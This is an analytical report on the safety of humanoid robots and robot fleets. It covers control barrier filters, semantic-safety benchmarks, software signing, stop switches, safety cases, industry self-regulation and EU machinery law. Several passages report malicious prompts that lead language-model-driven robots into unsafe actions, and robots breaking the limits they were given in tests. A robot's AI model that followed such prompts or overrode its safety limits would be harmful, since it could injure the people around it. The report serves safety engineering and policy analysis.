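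The German company Neura Robotics designed its 80-kilogram humanoid to try to regain its balance when a joint stops responding. If that fails, the robot folds down onto itself instead of toppling. Someone at its feet could still get hurt, and the method works only if enough joints still respond. Dexmate, a Californian company, mounts robot arms on a wheeled base that holds the battery and electronics, which keeps the center of gravity low. On a flat floor such a robot can probably lose power without falling, but it cannot climb stairs.

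The right safe state also depends on what the robot is doing. A robot lifting a patient should lower the patient before it shuts down, and one on a staircase should not sit down. Designers therefore need several safe states and a simple way to choose between them that still works when the main computer has failed. They also have to consider what happens if every robot enters its safe state at once, as Baidu's taxis did on fast roads in Wuhan.

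### Protection that does not rely on the learned model

A protective function should keep working even when the learned model makes a bad decision. The simplest examples are an emergency stop button and a circuit that cuts a motor's torque when it exceeds a fixed limit. More elaborate functions let the robot keep moving at a safe speed.

A control barrier function is a mathematical tool for doing this. Engineers choose a quantity *h* that measures the robot's safety margin, so that *h* is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. A filter between the learned model and the motors then allows only movements that satisfy:

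d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

Here d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the margin changes, and *α* (alpha) is a positive number that the engineers choose. The margin may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as less of it remains, so the robot can approach the limit but cannot cross it.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from people, so *h* is its distance from the nearest person minus 0.5 metres, and *α* is 1 per second. At 2.5 metres from someone who is standing still, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres a second. At 1 metre the limit is 0.5 metres a second, and at 0.5 metres the robot has to stop. If the person walks towards it at 1 metre a second, the robot has to start backing away when they are 1.5 metres apart. The learned model can output any movement command, and the filter replaces any unsafe command with the nearest safe one.

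The guarantee holds only if the robot locates people correctly and can carry out the safe movement. A robot with its back to a wall, for example, cannot retreat. Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker's laser or an accidental reflection can make a robot measure its surroundings wrongly, and the filter would then calculate correctly from a wrong distance.

It can also be difficult to keep the safety system separate from the rest of the robot. The chip company Nvidia has announced a safety system for humanoids that interprets sensor data and stops the robot when conditions are unsafe. Amit Goel, a senior director at Nvidia, said the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to communicate often. This should mean fewer unnecessary stops, but a fault or an intruder in one could reach the other through any connection between them. A basic limit on force should sit on hardware that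 the rest of the robot cannot rewrite, even if a more sophisticated system handles most situations first.

Warnings and training come last because they are the least reliable. Most of the robot-related deaths Layne recorded in the United States happened during maintenance, even though maintenance workers probably know more about a robot's dangers than most people nearby. Household robots will also be around toddlers and visitors who have had no training.

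### Teaching a robot what is harmful

A distance filter can keep a robot from bumping into a child, but not from putting a hot pan within the child's reach. Semantic safety means avoiding acts that are mechanically possible but harmful in context. It requires some understanding of the scene, so it depends on learned models, which are unpredictable.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests this understanding. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) explains how the team built it. They started with ordinary pictures of homes and offices, many from robots' cameras. An AI model suggested a dangerous change to each picture, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and an image generator drew it. The first model then wrote several situations for each picture, with good and bad instructions for each situation. For instance,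 picking up a chainsaw might be right for a demolition robot but not for one clearing a dinner table. The team also turned injury reports from American hospitals into written scenarios, and people voted on the right answers to many of the test questions.

The same process produced "robot constitutions", which are lists of plain-language rules that a developer puts at the start of a model's instructions. For each dangerous picture, the model wrote a rule to prevent the harm, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. Software merged the rules, and a model then looked for cases where a rule would give the wrong result and amended that rule. For example, Asimov's fictional First Law forbids a robot to injure a human, so a robot that followed it strictly might refuse to perform life-saving surgery. The amended version requires the robot to minimise harm instead. Such amendments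 raised one generated constitution's agreement with human judgement from 68.7 to 80.6 percent.

The best result was 84.3 percent, higher than Sermanet and colleagues got with constitutions written by people or with none, but nearly one answer in six was still wrong. Many of the questions describe unusual situations, so a robot in an ordinary kitchen might do better, but a similar failure rate would be unacceptable in a car brake. Sermanet and colleagues propose, but did not build, a separate, guarded computer that would check each instruction before it reached the robot's body.

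*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on a harder version of the benchmark and found that they recognised danger better in text than in video. The best three correctly identified the likely injury in written scenarios an average of 92.3 percent of the time, but the top score for judging how an action would change the danger was 74 percent. Accuracy at recognising risks fell by 27 percent for one model and 40 percent for another when they were given videos instead of text.

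The models did worst when they had to apply a particular robot's limits. In a typical task, the model was given a rule, such as a maximum weight for each arm, and had to point to the pictured objects that the robot could safely handle. Models broke the rule in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases. The smaller, faster models that could run on a robot without an internet connection generally did worse than the large ones. Giving models more time to reason helped, but a robot may not have that time when it is about to drop something.

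Some of this weakness seems easy to train away. After training on just 200 examples, a Google DeepMind model broke the rules less often than any of the other models. But those examples came from the same process as the test, so the improvement may not carry over fully to a real warehouse.

*Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's robotics models were 6 percent better than a general-purpose Gemini model at perceiving injury risks in text and 10 percent better in video. In July 2026 the company introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model that plans a robot's work refuses unsafe actions and asks a person for help when it is unsure. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) also says that the new planning model can stop a robot when someone comes too close. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid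 across the room* adds that the robot resumes only when the area is clear. This is a useful extra safeguard, but it depends on the learned model noticing the person, so it cannot replace a sensor that stops the robot directly.

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) documents that robots controlled by language models inherit those models' weakness to malicious instructions. Google DeepMind released a set of 1,500 test prompts for this problem in November. Its newest system, Gemini Robotics 2.5, behaved safely 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 73.5 percent for the July model, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. If the score covers all 1,500 prompts, about 18 still led to unsafe behavior. An attacker needs only one such prompt, which might work on every robot with the same model.

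Earlier tests by an outside company, Robocurve, were less encouraging. Robots exceeded an acceptable level of risk in 27 percent of trials, and in 88 percent when the testers blurred the camera images, according to Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*. The Iranian agency Mehr News, citing the Telegraph, reports that one Google model refused to stab a baby doll but put a can on a lit stove. These tests did not cover Gemini Robotics 2.5, so they do not contradict Google DeepMind's score, but they show that blurred images, which a dirty lens could cause, can change a score substantially.

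Google DeepMind does not treat these models as reliable enough to protect lives. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model card for its July planning model, tells customers not to use the model for safety-critical work in healthcare, transport or anywhere else a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Semantic safety will prevent many household accidents, but for now it should supplement limits on speed and force, not be a reason to relax them.

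### Safeguards for a whole fleet

Robots that are safe individually can still be dangerous as a fleet. This problem has received less attention than collisions and falls. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, while fewer addressed cybersecurity.

The first safeguard is to sign software. The maker uses a secret key to attach a digital signature to each update, and each robot uses a matching public key to check the signature. Anyone who takes a robot apart finds only the public key, which cannot produce new signatures. The robot should also reject old versions, because a thief could otherwise reinstall a properly signed version with a known flaw.

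A signature proves who approved an update but doesn't prove that the update is safe. In 2020 investigators discovered that intruders had slipped malicious code into software from the American company SolarWinds before the company signed it, and as many as 18,000 customers installed the compromised software. A robot maker can make such an attack harder by having independent teams build each update from the same source code and check that the results match, and then requiring several people to sign the update with separate keys.

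Releasing updates in stages limits the damage from mistakes that everyone missed. Suppose an update makes one robot in 1,000 misbehave each day. A one-day trial on 100 robots would have about a 10 percent chance of revealing the problem, and a three-day trial on 1,000 robots a 95 percent chance. If the trial found no problem, the maker could release the update to a tenth of the fleet before the rest. Staging will not catch malicious code that waits for a certain date, and it slows down urgent repairs. If intruders are already using a flaw, the maker has to weigh the danger of leaving most robots exposed for a week against the danger of a hasty fix.

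Each robot should also have its own keys for receiving commands and identifying itself, so that a thief who extracts the keys from one robot cannot command the others. Limiting each operator's account to one group of robots serves a similar purpose. If a million robots are split evenly into 1,000 groups with separate keys, someone who steals one operator's account can command only 1,000 robots. The robots have to enforce this limit themselves, because an intruder who controls the central server could remove a limit enforced only there.

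A robot fleet needs a stop channel separate from the one that carries ordinary commands, so that one fault cannot disable both. The stop channel should have its own keys, servers and, if possible, network, and the staff who run it should not also run the fleet. People near a robot should always be able to stop it by hand.

These measures would make it much harder to turn a fleet into a weapon. They would protect less against the company's own leaders, or a government that could compel them, because someone has to control access to the fleet.

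### The stop switch as a target

A switch that could stop every robot in the world would be very attractive to attackers. If hospitals, farms and power companies depended on the robots, using the switch could cause the kind of catastrophe it was meant to prevent. A government could threaten to use it against a foreign country, and coup plotters could use it to disable robots guarding their opponents.

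Requiring several people to approve a shutdown makes the switch harder for an intruder to misuse, but it can also delay the response to a real emergency. If five people in different countries hold keys and any three can stop the fleet, an intruder would have to steal three keys, but the company might need an hour to find three keyholders who are awake and agree. Robots can instead be designed to stop unless they regularly receive permission to continue. This avoids the delay, but it lets an attacker stop the fleet by jamming the network.

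The best compromise is probably to make it easy to stop a few robots and hard to stop many. Anyone should be able to stop the robot in front of them, and a hospital should be able to stop its own robots. An order to stop all robots in a region should require several keyholders and expire after a few hours unless they renew it. A fleet-wide order could limit the robots' speed and force and block new software, while letting them keep working. Staff on site should be able to return a robot to basic duties without contacting the maker. Some hijacked robots would still be moving slowly, but that is usually less dangerous than having a million essential robots that nobody can restart.

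A simple switch that stopped every humanoid robot worldwide would do little harm today, because it would inconvenience only a few laboratories and factories. The harm would grow as people came to depend on robots, so a company that installs such a switch now should plan to replace it before its robots become essential.

### What testing cannot prove

Safeguards need testing, but tests provide only limited evidence about rare failures. Koetsier (2026) points out in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that a polished demonstration does not show how a robot will behave in the rare and confusing situations that determine whether it is safe. Even long trials have this problem.

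Rachman and colleagues imagine a robot that is 99 percent reliable and makes 10,000 movements a day, 100 of them mistakes. Most of these mistakes would be harmless, such as dropping a sock. A company can easily measure mistakes this frequent, but it would have much more difficulty showing that a dangerous one happens less than once in 100 million hours, which is roughly what the main international standard for electronic safety systems requires at its strictest level.

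If dangerous failures happen at random at a rate *λ* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below *λ*, testers need enough hours to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

*T* = ln(20)/*λ* ≈ 3/*λ*

Showing with 95% confidence that a robot's failure rate is below one in 100 million hours would take about 300 million hours of testing without a failure. 10,000 robots running day and night would need about 3.4 years to complete those hours. If one failure occurred, the total needed would rise to about 474 million hours, or 5.4 years.

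American drivers had about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

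Software updates also make robots harder to test. If a company updates its 10,000 robots every week and treats each version as a new product, each version gets at most 1.68 million hours of use. Even if there are no failures in that time, engineers can conclude only that the failure rate is below about one in 560,000 hours. They can reuse some evidence from earlier versions when an update changes very little, but it is hard to know whether a small change to a learned model will have small effects.

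The other difficulty, which matters more for catastrophes, is that the calculation counts every hour of each robot's work as separate evidence. That is reasonable for worn bearings but not for faults that hit the whole fleet at once. Ten thousand robots experience the same 3.4 years, with the same storms, network failures and calendar dates. For random events that affect all of them, the company has 3.4 years of evidence, not 300 million hours. A perfect record over that time would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only fleet-wide failures that happen more often than about once every 14 months, no matter how many robots the company ran.

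Simulation can add millions of hours of testing and include earthquakes that have not happened. But its results are only as accurate as the simulated world, and engineers can include only the disasters they have thought of.

### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms write them. They start with a claim about the whole system, divide it into smaller claims, and give evidence for each. A safety case can support conclusions that testing the complete machine could not, because it also draws on physics, design and tests of separate parts.

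Suppose a company wants to claim that its warehouse robot will seriously injure someone less than once in 100 million hours. It could argue that the learned model gives a dangerous command less than once in 1,000 hours, and that a separate limiter misses fewer than one in 100,000 of those commands. Multiplying the two gives the required rate. About 3,000 hours without a dangerous command would support the first claim with 95 percent confidence, and about 300,000 trials without a miss would support the second. A test bench that ran a trial every ten seconds would finish in five weeks. The company would need somewhat more testing to be 95 percent confident in both claims together, but still far less than the 300 million injury-free hours needed to support the overall claim directly.

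Multiplying the two failure probabilities is valid only if the limiter is no more likely to fail when the model does. The safety case must also support this assumption, for instance by showing that the limiter has its own sensors and power supply and that no update can alter it. Reviewers should spend most of their time on this part, because a hidden connection between the model and the limiter could make the real risk thousands of times higher than the calculated risk.

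People can also use a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that caused the fire, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. A robot company with a good record and a launch date could easily make the same mistake, so the reviewers should include people whose job is to prove the case wrong.

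Attackers are a deeper problem, as they are for the beta-factor model. If a flaw in the limiter appears once in 100,000 trials, an intruder can look for the conditions that trigger it and then create them every time, on every robot. New methods of attack also appear after reviewers have approved the case. Feng and colleagues warn that engineers who assess accidental faults and attacks separately can miss dangers that arise when software, sensors and motors interact.

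A company can make useful claims about how much damage an attack could do without estimating how likely it is to succeed. It can argue that an intruder with complete control of the software could not make the robot exceed a certain force, because the motors are too weak. It can also argue that an operator's stolen key reaches at most 1,000 robots, and have outside testers try to reach more. Such limits are hardest to support for the update system, because it has to reach every robot.

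## What industry can do by itself

Robot makers could adopt most of these safeguards without waiting for a law. They may not want to, because safeguards cost money and a competitor might skip them. Under an industry-led approach, firms and their associations try to solve this problem by writing common rules and enforcing them on one another.

### The case for self-governance

Companies often know about a hazard before anyone else. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo could see requests to its remote assistants piling up, while firefighters could see only that its cars were in the way. A regulator has to ask the company for this kind of information, and has to know what to ask for.

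An industry can also act before a law exists. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, defines governance as everything that shapes and steers a technology, including how scientists are trained and what their colleagues, funders and professional bodies expect of them. These influences can reach an engineer years before any legislator hears of the project. Sundaram objects to the idea that governments must either regulate science strictly or leave it alone, but she also doubts that markets could govern the largest risks, since no insurer could pay out after human extinction.

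Voluntary rules can also cross borders more easily than laws. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, written for the free-market R Street Institute, Thierer (2023) argues that a global regulator would be unwise and is unlikely to work, because governments will not give up military technology that their rivals are developing. He also expects developers to move to whichever country treats them best. He therefore puts more faith in "soft law" (informal norms, standards and agreements) and in professional bodies with members around the world. One of his models is the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose engineers settle for rough agreement on a technical standard and improve it as they use it.

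Device makers have a strong reason to follow internet standards, because a device that ignores them cannot exchange data with other devices. Robot makers have less reason to follow safety standards, because a robot that ignores them can work well until it hurts someone, and it may be cheaper. Thierer himself expects unenforceable treaties to do little to restrain weapons developers, and unenforceable promises by companies have the same weakness. His point about developers moving abroad is also weaker for robots than for software, because customs officers can stop imported robots at a port.

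Neither Thierer nor Sundaram would rely on industry alone to oversee itself. Thierer wants governments and campaign groups involved, and accepts that a few uses, such as pervasive facial recognition by police, may need stricter rules. Sundaram treats self-governance as one tool among many.

A company that knows about a hazard may also fail to act on it. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California. He claims Figure fired him that September, days after he made his most detailed safety complaints. He says he had warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also alleges that the company weakened a safety plan after showing it to investors. Figure says it dismissed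 him for poor performance and that his allegations are false.

If Gruendel is right, Figure knew about the danger before anyone outside the company did and punished him for pointing it out. Whether or not he is right, outsiders had no way to learn of the dispute until he sued. An industry-led system would need a way for engineers to take such complaints to somebody outside the company.

### How engineers write robot safety standards

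The robotics industry's most developed form of self-governance is the consensus standard. The main one for industrial robots, ISO 10218, comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies. If enough of these bodies support a proposal for a new standard and offer experts, a working group writes a draft, which the national bodies comment on and later vote on. Most of the experts work for robot makers, suppliers, installers or testing laboratories, and their employers usually pay for their time.

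A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 24 countries voted, seven could block it. The process therefore favours rules that most of the industry can accept. It also favours organisations that can afford to send someone to years of meetings, and few unions or consumer groups can.

ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218 in early 2025, 14 years after the previous one. The new edition sorts robots into two classes by mass, force and speed, and is more explicit about which safety functions each class needs and how reliable they must be. It also incorporates the force and pressure limits from the separate specification for robots that work beside people. The term "collaborative" now applies to the whole task, including the tool and the workplace, rather than to the robot alone, because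 an arm that is harmless with a sponge may be dangerous with a knife.

The 2025 edition also added cybersecurity requirements for cases where an intruder could make a robot unsafe. This change is the most relevant to catastrophic risk, but it covers one robot and its surroundings. A manufacturer could meet the standard with every robot it sells and still control a million of them from one badly protected server. The standard also excludes military robots and household products, and contains little about learned control.

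Two-legged robots need their own standard because older rules generally treat cutting the power as safe, but a robot that has to balance actively can fall when it loses power. ISO 25785-1 will cover industrial robots of this kind. According to Mint, the panel working on it expects to publish by mid-2028. ISO normally gives a project up to three years and this one began in 2025, so that date is roughly normal. The panel also has to settle hard technical questions, such as how to measure a robot's stability and how to test a fall, and it has very few accidents to learn from.

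The delay matters because makers are already selling the robots. Counterpoint Research estimated that they shipped about 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, they will ship about 110,000 more before the standard exists. Large customers could ask for interim safety measures. ISO could not require such measures because it has no power to enforce its standards, although contracts and laws often refer to them.

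### The 2022 pledge not to arm robots

In October 2022 six robotics companies published an open letter promising not to arm their general-purpose robots. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) lists the signatories as Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. The companies were worried about public trust, partly because a few people had publicised their homemade attempts to arm commercial robots. The letter followed about a year of discussion in the field, according to Scott's post for Open Robotics, *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*.

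The companies promised not to arm their robots or the software that runs them, and not to support others in doing so. They also said they would review customers' plans "when possible" and "explore" technical features that could reduce the danger. They did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement, and they called on policymakers to prohibit misuse.

The letter's only firm promise is not to arm robots or help others do so, and even that is open to interpretation. If a company sells an ordinary robot to a dealer and the dealer sells it to an army, the company can claim that it didn't help anyone arm a robot. The letter also provides for no inspectors or penalties, and it gives the signatories no way to investigate or remove a company that breaks its promise.

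Boston Dynamics says it vets customers by discussing their intended uses before a sale and staying in contact afterwards, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Boston Dynamics and Others Pledge not to Weaponize Robots in Open Letter* (2022). It also forbids uses that violate privacy or civil rights laws. Such vetting is practical for Boston Dynamics' robot dog, which cost about $75,000 when it went on sale. It would be much harder for Unitree, whose Go2 robot dog costs $1,600. Unitree sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025, or about 50 a day, according to Reuters' *How U.S. military funding propelled China’s robot dogs*.

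Unitree also appears to have the worst record of the signatories. Reuters reports that Chinese state television has shown Go2 robots alongside Chinese troops, and a modified version of another Unitree model firing a mounted rifle. *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that an armed version of a newer model, the AS2-W, appeared in military drills in Mongolia in 2026, but this claim needs confirmation. Unitree says its products are for civilian use. It is unclear who fitted the weapons or whether the company knew, so these reports do not prove that Unitree broke its promise.

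On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies, which restricts what the American armed forces can buy from it (Mondaq's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities To The 1260H List* explains the legal effects). The following month the Federal Communications Commission banned imports of future models of foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots. These decisions also protect American companies from a cheaper competitor, so they are weak evidence about Unitree's conduct. But they can reduce Unitree's sales, which the pledge cannot do.

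Companies that never signed the letter have continued to supply armed forces. Ghost Robotics, an American maker of robot dogs, said at the time that it would not tell its government customers how to use its machines. The US government has now cleared a model based on the company's Vision 60 robot, armed with grenade launchers or shotguns, for operational testing. A $6.5 million contract covers 14 robots and 28 weapon modules, according to 24 Kanal's *Від розвідки до вогню* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. In February 2026 a Chinese arms maker exhibited a robot dog with four anti-tank missiles in Riyadh and offered it for export (Forbes' *Kineski robotski psi naoružani su raketama i mijenjaju budućnost ratovanja* (2026)). In both cases a person still controls the weapon.

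A signatory could do some military work without clearly breaking the pledge. At a Beijing robot show in August 2026, a state-owned aircraft company displayed a humanoid that it is developing to load missiles onto planes (Feng, 2026, *Chinese firms showcase robots’ potential in aviation, security and military applications*). The robot would carry out an essential step in an attack without being a weapon itself.

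The pledge may have made it harder for private buyers to arm the more expensive robots, though nobody seems to have measured this. It has done little to keep armed robots out of armies, which can buy from other companies. It is also poorly suited to preventing a global catastrophe, because none of the six signatories is a major drone maker, and small drones are a much more plausible means of mass killing than robot dogs.

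### What biologists agreed at Asilomar

Supporters of self-governance often point to an agreement among biologists in the 1970s. Researchers had learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried that the results might be dangerous. In 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and several colleagues publicly asked scientists to postpone certain experiments until they could discuss them at a conference. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied, even though nobody had been hurt and Berg acknowledged that the pause would delay or end some worthwhile research.

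About 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. After three days they agreed on broad guidelines. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories, researchers would develop safer host organisms for recombinant DNA, and the most dangerous experiments would have to wait. Sundaram notes that these guidelines became the basis for much of the field's regulation in the United States and elsewhere.

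The agreement shows that experts can act on a danger before it causes harm. However, the scientists gave up less than companies would under a robotics agreement. The pause lasted only about seven months. Many of the scientists also depended on government grants, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health made its guidelines a condition of its funding. A robot company that paused for seven months could lose its customers to a competitor, and no single funder could make its competitors pause.

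The biologists also chose a narrow agenda. Only one bioethicist attended, and Sundaram says that the organisers excluded biological warfare and gene therapy. The historian Charles Weiner wrote that they had defined the issue as "a technical problem to be solved by technical means". At about the same time, the Soviet Union was expanding a secret biological weapons programme. Laboratory guidelines could not have stopped that programme, but the omission shows how easily a profession can agree on the risks it knows how to manage and leave out a larger one. The robotics pledge has a similar gap, because its signatories accept existing military technology.

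### Why peer pressure worked for nuclear operators

The strongest example of industry self-regulation comes from American nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident released little radiation but badly damaged public confidence in every nuclear plant. That December the companies that ran the plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other plants, visit each plant about every two years to watch the crews at work and grade the plant.

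In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained why the companies took these grades seriously. Another accident anywhere might have led the government or the public to close every plant, so each chief executive had a reason to care how the worst-run company operated. INPO kept its reports confidential, which encouraged plant staff to be frank, but it let the executives know how they compared, so a poor grade embarrassed an executive in front of the peers whose opinion mattered most to him.

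Embarrassment was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. The owner did not act decisively until the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the owner's board that senior management was to blame, and the company's two top executives soon left.

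Leaving INPO would also be expensive, because the industry's mutual insurer requires membership. In 2010 INPO's chief executive testified that a typical plant had gone from about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to none. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC tightened its rules during the same period, so nobody can say how much. INPO and the NRC also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid down to a thin inner lining.

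### Why Responsible Care fell short

The chemical industry tried something similar with weaker enforcement. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the main American trade association for chemical makers adopted Responsible Care, a programme that Canadian companies had started. Every member had to accept its principles and follow its codes on issues like pollution and accident prevention. But members reported their own progress, the association did not send inspectors, and during the programme's first decade it expelled no one for breaking the codes.

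Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether this worked in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering about 3,600 factories owned by 1,500 companies, some in the programme and some not. They weighted each chemical by how toxic it was, then compared each factory's emissions with those expected of a factory of its size in the same industry that year. In simplified form, a factory's score was:

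score = ln(actual emissions / expected emissions)

If a factory released 30 tonnes when 20 was typical, its score would be ln(30/20), or about 0.41. If the typical amount then fell to 18 tonnes and the factory still released 30, its score would rise to about 0.51. A company's score therefore doesn't improve if it only matches the improvements everyone else is making. King and Lenox combined the scores of each company's factories and tracked how they changed from year to year.

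King and Lenox found that companies with higher emissions than others in their industry were more likely to join the programme, and that members improved more slowly than non-members. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the work to others. The study gives no evidence that joining made companies cleaner, but it does not prove that joining made them worse, because the factories reported their own emissions and members could have differed from non-members in ways the study did not measure.

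Later research found more mixed effects. In two studies published in 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that the programme raised members' toxic air pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar factories, but cut their accidents by about two-thirds. A plausible explanation is that an explosion can destroy the company's own factory, while pollution mostly harms other people.

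If this explanation is right, robot makers will cooperate best on hazards that cost them money, such as falls and collisions that lead to lawsuits. They will have less reason to prevent a fleet-wide disaster, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. A company worth $9 billion, roughly what investors thought Unitree was worth in August 2026, would lose no more in a $10 trillion disaster than in a $10 billion one.

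### Whether robotics meets the conditions

INPO, the US nuclear power industry's safety body, succeeded with a fairly small group of companies whose reputations depended on one another. It inspected their plants, leaving was not a practical option for them, and a regulator could shut down a plant that ignored INPO. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety program, began without independent inspections and never used its power to expel members. The robotics industry now meets few of the conditions under which INPO succeeded.

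China's economic planning agency counted more than 150 humanoid makers in November 2025, several times the number of companies that founded INPO. Sales are more concentrated. Unitree sold more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, between about a quarter and two-fifths of the world total, depending on whether Interact Analysis's or Omdia's estimate of that total is used. An agreement among a handful of large makers could therefore cover most new robots, though their market shares could change quickly while the industry is this young.

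A robot maker's failure sometimes hurts its competitors' reputations too, which gives them a reason to help prevent it. After Baidu's taxis stalled in Wuhan, the Chinese government reportedly stopped issuing new licences to any driverless-car company. But after a car belonging to the American company Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, California suspended Cruise's permits and let its competitor Waymo continue operating. A company that expects to gain customers from a competitor's accident has little reason to help prevent it.

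Competition also makes inspection harder. When INPO began, most American electricity companies had a monopoly in their own region, so they lost little by showing each other their mistakes. Robot makers compete for the same customers and investors, and are often based in countries that regard each other as military rivals. Unitree is unlikely to let engineers from Boston Dynamics examine its update server, and the American government might not want Boston Dynamics to give Unitree's engineers access to its server either. An independent team could inspect both, provided it kept their secrets. Testing laboratories already certify individual robot models, but this certification does not show who can send commands to the whole fleet.

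Expulsion from an industry association would not hurt a robot maker much at present because no association controls anything it needs. DNA suppliers have the same problem with competitors that never join their screening consortium. Insurers could change this by refusing to cover robots from makers that failed an inspection, as the nuclear industry's insurer can refuse companies outside INPO. Carmakers and warehouse companies could act sooner by requiring the inspection in their purchasing contracts. Neither insurers nor these buyers would have much influence over a company that sold mainly to an army.

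A regulator that can step in is the condition robot makers are least able to create for themselves. Self-driving car companies already have one, since a state or national government can take their cars off the road. Makers of warehouse humanoids face much less scrutiny before an accident. If an industry inspector found that an intruder could use one company's update server to take over every robot it had sold, and the company refused to fix it, the inspector would struggle in most countries to find an official who could stop the sales before anyone got hurt.

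## What law can require, and where law alone falls short

In the European Union, officials can already stop the sale of a dangerous robot before it hurts anyone. National authorities can order a maker to correct a machine, withdraw it from sale or recall it from customers. From 20 January 2027 they will judge most new robots by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006. Several related laws take effect around the same time:

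| Date | What changes in the European Union |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Makers of connected products must start reporting attacks that exploit flaws in them |
| 9 December 2026 | New liability rules cover products that reach the market after this date |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining duties of the Cyber Resilience Act apply |
| 2 August 2028 | New safety rules for AI in machinery must apply by this date |

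### What the Machinery Regulation requires of a robot

The regulation makes the usual order of safeguards compulsory, with safer design first and warnings last. Some of its requirements also bear on attacks and faults that could reach a whole fleet:

- The robot's controls must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" to make it dangerous.
- A remote device that communicates with the robot must not be able to create a hazard. This should cover a hijacked update server.
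- The robot must record changes to its software, and makers must keep a log of safety software versions for five years.
- A robot that has some autonomy and changes its own behaviour must stay within its defined task and space, and someone must always be able to correct it.
- Losing power or a network connection must not create a hazard.

The last rule would forbid a design like the one that reportedly left Baidu's taxis standing on a fast road if the regulation covered cars. A limit that matters more for catastrophes is that the regulation requires machines to fail safely, but does not require that people can manage without them. If a hospital's robots lose their connection, lower their patients gently into bed and stop, they have all complied, even if the hospital has nobody else to feed the patients.

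The regulation excludes weapons and machines designed for armies or police forces, so it does nothing about drones built for mass killing or robots that might help a ruler seize power. Other laws cover cars, aircraft and most farm tractors. The regulation also excludes research machines for temporary use in laboratories. It would probably apply to a permanent cloud lab, but only to protect workers from the robot arms. It would not protect the public from a pathogen the arms had helped to make.

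Most makers can check their own compliance with the regulation. Perlo and colleagues describe independent evaluators testing machines, but the regulation requires an outside check only for certain categories, including safety systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. For example, an independent body has to assess a learned vision system that stops a humanoid when a child comes near. But if the humanoid relies on a conventional force limiter to protect the child, the maker can usually certify the robot without an outside check, even though a learned model chooses its movements.

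This may encourage makers to use simple limiters, which would be good. But the regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a model that stops learning before the robot goes on sale counts. The regulation may therefore not cover most vision-language-action models, because makers train them in advance and then release new versions as updates.

### How industry standards become part of the law

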